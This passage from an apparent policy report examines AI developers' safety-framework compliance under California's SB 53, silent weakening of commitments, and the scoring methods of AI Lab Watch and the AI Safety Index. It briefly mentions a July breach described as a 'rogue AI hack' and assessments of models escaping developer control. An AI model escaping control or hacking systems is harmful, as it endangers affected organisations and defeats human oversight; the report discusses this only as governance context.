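Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends largely on whether it promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. It committed to putting "details" of its assessments in a system card or other report, so it could argue that it had assigned tiers privately and was free to leave them out. But SB 53 separately requires a public summary of catastrophic risk assessments, including any that cover a model escaping its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the new framework, it apparently owed the public a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it broke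 the framework.

OpenAI's best remaining argument is that the alignment tests in Astra's card amount to that summary, although the card doesn't call them that. This might satisfy the wording of the law, but it does little to serve the purpose of the tiers, because a reader of the card still cannot tell which tier Astra belongs to or which safeguards OpenAI must therefore apply.

California had announced no known enforcement action over either dispute by early December 2026. That does not clear OpenAI, because a representative of the attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher doubts that such sums deter a company valued at $730 billion.

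The public debate has moved towards changing California's AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, called in August for a tougher version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The July breach of Hugging Face was serious, but that alone did not make it a violation of the existing law, which did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

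### When a company rewrites the rule

A company can also avoid a breach by weakening its framework before a model reaches the old limit. SB 53 allows this, but requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Zhu measured how often frameworks weaken by comparing twelve pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes.

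Readers would have struggled to learn this from the companies. Companies that published an account of their changes did not clearly identify 64% of the material ones, and gave no hint of 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a policy, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to include a doubling of the recent pace as an illustration. The company deleted the doubling in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its definitions. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the classification in Zhu's study and no other person repeated it independently. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes on purpose.

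Some silent changes may break a commitment. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* allow companies to change their approach but require them to explain their reasons publicly. Zhu found no public explanation for any of xAI's four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes and came after SB 53 took effect. Zhu may have missed a statement and does not accuse xAI of violating the law, but a tracker would have good reason to ask xAI for its justification.

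Anthropic's case is harder to judge. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the new framework much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her account, only Anthropic's vague promises were legally binding, not its detailed ones. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because Anthropic had made it easy to follow.

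Anthropic presents much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years. It explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it wants to keep that policy focused on its central measures against catastrophic risk and will address other legal requirements in separate documents. This is a sensible reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the binding one should contain weaker commitments, since Anthropic could have put its main safeguards in both.

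OpenAI now has a similar pair of documents and the opposite problem. It assessed Astra under its older framework and is accused of neglecting the one it wrote to comply with the law. Before alleging a violation, a tracker therefore has to establish which document the company designated as its legal framework.

In February 2026 Anthropic also removed from its voluntary policy the promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. It explained that decision at length, but Zhu found that the explanation did not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of those 58 affects the tracking of evaluations. The old policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The new one calls for risk reports every three to six months, and Anthropic announced that schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the compute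 trigger. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions of the policy but not for this one, which is the largest.

A serious argument for dropping the pause is that it gives staff a strong reason to read test results favourably, since a bad result would force their company to stop while its rivals continued. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A strict rule could then make the evaluations less trustworthy, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than an openly weaker rule.

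GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* on balance favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This does not show that the others were following Anthropic.

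Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended flexible rules more broadly, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, so SB 53 is arguably stronger for leaving the details to technologists. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed, so a law that produces evidence about what companies do is a reasonable start.

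Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards, but she does not think companies should write their own either. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. No comparable body exists for AI. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers currently define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

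The need for flexibility is a good reason to let companies revise their frameworks, but it doesn't justify revising them without announcing the changes. Zhu proposes that companies list every commitment they change and state whether they have strengthened or weakened it. Such a list would take little work and would leave companies as free to adapt as they are now.

Trackers can record a third result alongside "kept" and "broken" for cases where a company complied with a rule it had weakened. The entry should give the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment belongs in this category. So would any future xAI model that scores above 50% on MASK, because xAI's framework no longer rules out such a score.

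## Combining the evidence into a grade: AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index

A tracker can produce dozens of findings about each company, but many readers would rather have a single grade, which AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both provide. AI Lab Watch relied on one person's judgement and published its weights, while the Index averages letter grades from experts who each choose their own weights. Neither gives a separate score for how promptly a company publishes its system cards.

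### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard from scratch in May 2025. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, collected public information on what each company was doing, and scored each company on each action. He grouped the actions into seven categories and weighted the actions and categories by their importance for safety and by how informative the evidence was. The scores below, from AI Lab Watch (2025), were current on 13 July 2025.

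| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
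| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = sum of (category weight × category score)

Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment contributed about 12 of its 27 points, and its safety research contributed almost 10 more.

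To score well on risk assessment, a company had to test whether its models had, or were close to having, dangerous capabilities, including through experiments on how much a model helps people. It also had to prepare to check how models would behave in high-stakes situations. Even Anthropic earned less than half the available credit. In the last version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman raised Meta and xAI from 1% to 6% and OpenAI from 32% to 34%, and left Anthropic and Google DeepMind unchanged.

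Published weights let readers see why a company got its score and recalculate it for their own purposes. Google DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI overall, largely because of its safety research. A reader interested only in testing and disclosure could count just the risk assessment and risk information categories, keeping their relative weights of 27 to 8. OpenAI would then score 32% and Google DeepMind 25%. The table also shows that xAI and Microsoft both scored 3%, xAI mostly for sharing information and Microsoft mostly for research.

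On the site, Stein-Perlman called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls" and endorsed "the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers. A reader responded by asking why the site had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the scores helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

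Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or 100% would mean. A score of 37% means that a company earned 37% of the credit available for the listed actions. One person decided what to list and how much credit to give, so the score is not an estimate of how safe the company is.

None of the seven categories specifically covers timing. AI Lab Watch also had a page listing companies' commitments, but when Stein-Perlman announced the page, it was "not connected to the scorecard". Breaking a promise to publish a document would therefore not automatically have lowered a company's score.

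The September 2025 notice ending maintenance of AI Lab Watch left open that Stein-Perlman might return to the site or hand it to someone else. Without an update, its scores describe companies as they were before any 2026 models came out. The AI Safety Index still uses part of his work, a record of companies' safety research, and adds later papers to it.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

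The AI Safety Index first appeared in November 2024, and the summer 2026 edition is the fourth. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for this edition, mainly based on their positions on a public leaderboard of model performance on 11 April 2026 and whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

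The institute assesses these companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). It carried over 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on companies' responses to major safety incidents and on military use of AI.

Staff collected public evidence until 3 June. On 20 April they sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose. Five of the nine replied, and xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

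The institute then gave its evidence sheets to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so a domain could receive fewer than seven grades. On the institute's scale for risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with strong independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. The scale doesn't set weights for the indicators, so a reviewer who considers outside testing essential can base the grade mostly on that, while another gives it little weight.

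The last step is to average the grades:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades

overall score = average of the six domain scores

An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with intermediate values for plus and minus grades. Each domain counts for one-sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each one in existential safety would count 2.5 times as much toward the overall score as each one in information sharing.

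### The grades

The table compares the summer 2026 results with the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
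| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not listed | F (0.33) | F | D- |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, although its score dropped by only 0.03. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3) despite being much closer to a B- (2.7). On that basis, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text, while Axios reported a C.

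A change of 0.03 can come from small differences of opinion. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from B to B-, the overall score falls by 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's decline. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators since the last edition, which could also have affected the score. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is much harder to explain in these ways.

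Three companies have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute ranks OpenAI first among them, citing its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a B in this domain in winter. Z.ai fell from D+ to F, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fell from D to F. It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from thinner disclosure and how much from stricter reviewing, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

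### Where timing enters

None of the 37 indicators measures how often a company releases models or how long it takes to publish documentation. Such a measure would seem to fit under information sharing, but none of the ten indicators there covers even whether a company published a system card. They include publishing a chatbot's hidden instructions, signing the EU's Code of Practice, reporting serious incidents and taking positions on AI legislation. Two of the ten concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

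System cards provide most of the evidence on dangerous capability evaluations in the risk assessment domain. The domain's sheets name each company's flagship model but do not give the release date of the model or its card, so a reviewer who relied on them could not tell whether a card had come out late.

The effect of a late card therefore depends on the cut-off. If a company released a model in March, a full card published in May would provide the same evidence at the 3 June cut-off as one published on release day, but a card published on 4 June would provide none until the next edition. Missing the cut-off by one day could hurt a company's grade more than a two-month delay that ended before it. Google benefited from a similar effect in 2025, when the institute counted the later, longer version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

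A missing card has a more visible effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral reported no dangerous capability evaluations for their flagship models, and all three got an F for risk assessment. But the effect on the overall grade is limited. If Anthropic had published nothing about its tests and received an F in that domain, and its other domain scores had stayed the same, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to roughly 2.25, and it would still have had a C.

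Reviewers can choose to take timing into account, for example by marking a company down for missing the release-day deadline in the state laws. The institute quotes that deadline beside the indicator on dangerous capability evaluations, but only as context, and it does not base its grading thresholds on the laws.

According to the sheet on outside testing, the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI disclosed that outside tests finished after broad internal use of the model had begun, while Meta's finished before. The sheet has no information on this order for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

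OpenAI's answer led to a recommendation that the company assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind received no such recommendation, though they may have followed the same order. The institute also calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this, although its own sheet includes Meta's answer. OpenAI still came first in the domain, so its answer cannot have lowered its score much, but a company can attract criticism by answering a question that others leave blank.

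### A worked example of averaging

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model. Alder publishes a system card the same day, but the card has results for only two of the Index's five areas of dangerous capability and compares the model only with Alder's previous one. Birch publishes its card 40 days after release. It covers all five areas, gives scores for human experts and describes work by two outside testers, one of whom had three weeks' access before release.

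Three reviewers grade both companies on risk assessment.

| Reviewer's main concern | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the tests | D (1.0) | B+ (3.3) |
| Whether users had the results when they began using the model | B- (2.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Both | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) |
| Average | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |

The second reviewer is going beyond the institute's scale, which does not mention punctuality. If all three reviewers followed the scale closely, Birch would probably beat Alder easily, and its delay would not lower its grade. Depending on the reviewer, lateness could therefore either have no effect on the grade or cancel out good testing, and readers could not tell which had happened.

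Separate columns would show the difference.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Days since its previous flagship | 45 | 120 |
| Documentation lag | 0 days | 40 days |
| Areas with test results | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Comparison | Its own previous model | Human experts |
| Outside testers | None | 2 |
| Testing time | Unknown | At least 21 days |
| Risk assessment grade | C | C |

Alder needs to do more testing, which could take months and require new staff. Birch may need only to publish work it had already finished by release day. Neither company could tell from a shared grade of C what to fix. The grade would not help customers much either. A business that adopted Birch's model on release day would have had no test results for 40 days, and one that adopted Alder's would have had a card with little in it.

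A tracker could still combine the columns into one number for readers who want one. If it published the weights, as AI Lab Watch did, anyone who cared more about prompt publication could change them.

### Objections and the institute's answers

Missing information is the hardest problem for both scorecards, because a company that reports no tests may have run none or may not have published them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It says it chose indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies, and it uses a company survey to fill gaps. Z.ai replied to the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not reply, so the sheet records only that there was no public mention of such testing.

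Reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The absence of complaints is weak evidence either way, because it might reflect a good workplace or employees too frightened to speak.

The two scorecards also treat undisclosed security measures differently. Stein-Perlman made preparing for extreme security 12% of his overall score and gave five of the seven companies zero for it. The institute left out companies' spending on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. His approach may penalise companies for keeping sensible secrets. The institute's can give a good grade to a company with poor security, but it at least avoids presenting missing information as a measurement.

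Even when companies answer, the institute has to rely on what they say, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. This edition's questions about companies' ties to outside evaluators have the same limitation, since the companies answer those too.

Differences between reviewers are partly deliberate. The institute wants experts to use their judgement, and accepts that this makes grading less consistent and that their backgrounds shape their views. Reviewers could disagree, for example, about a promise to pause development only if competitors do the same. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's move to a conditional pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But AI Lab Watch's announcement of its commitments page had recommended conditional promises for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company to take alone. A reviewer who agreed with that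 recommendation might have given Anthropic some credit for the same document.

Averaging the reviewers' grades is reasonable, but readers should be able to see where reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from five reviewers who all gave a C, or from a panel split between B and D. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

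One reviewer raised a different concern, that companies might use safety comparisons to promote their products when the companies differ only marginally on the largest risks. The reviewers' grades are meant to guard against this by using absolute standards. No company got more than a C+ overall, but the one that came first can still advertise its rank.

Finally, an index that appears twice a year soon becomes outdated. The risk assessment sheets cover Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. By 5 December the evidence was 185 days old, more than three times the median interval between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

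A single grade can also combine evidence about several versions of a company's models. For xAI, the institute used Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for the policy on modifying models and Grok 4.3 for most benchmark scores. For DeepSeek, it used V4 for risk assessment but V3.2 for incident reporting. This makes sense when judging a company, but the overall grade does not describe any particular model.

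The Future of Life Institute states the cut-off date on the Index's web page and keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow changes between editions. Periodic editions with a cut-off date work well for things that change slowly, such as a company's legal structure or whistleblowing policy, but release dates and system cards change too quickly. A tracker could update those columns after every release and leave the expert grading to the twice-yearly editions.

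### Two other indexes

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure more directly and covers 13 developers. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, but both earned a B- for information sharing in the AI Safety Index. These results are compatible because a company can keep a model's design secret while publishing a good deal about its policies and incidents.

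As a group, the five developers that let anyone download their models outscored the other eight in every area of Stanford's index, though three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) finished in the bottom half overall. Outsiders can test a downloadable model themselves, which partly makes up for a missing system card, but they still cannot find out what the developer tested before releasing it.

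The AI Agent Index covers thirty agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks for their users. Only four had a system card written specifically for the agent. The others may run on models that have their own cards, but those cards may not cover what the agent can do once it has tools and permission to act. A tracker that matches cards only to models could therefore record a lag of zero for an agent whose own risks nobody has documented. To avoid this, the log needs a separate row for each agent.
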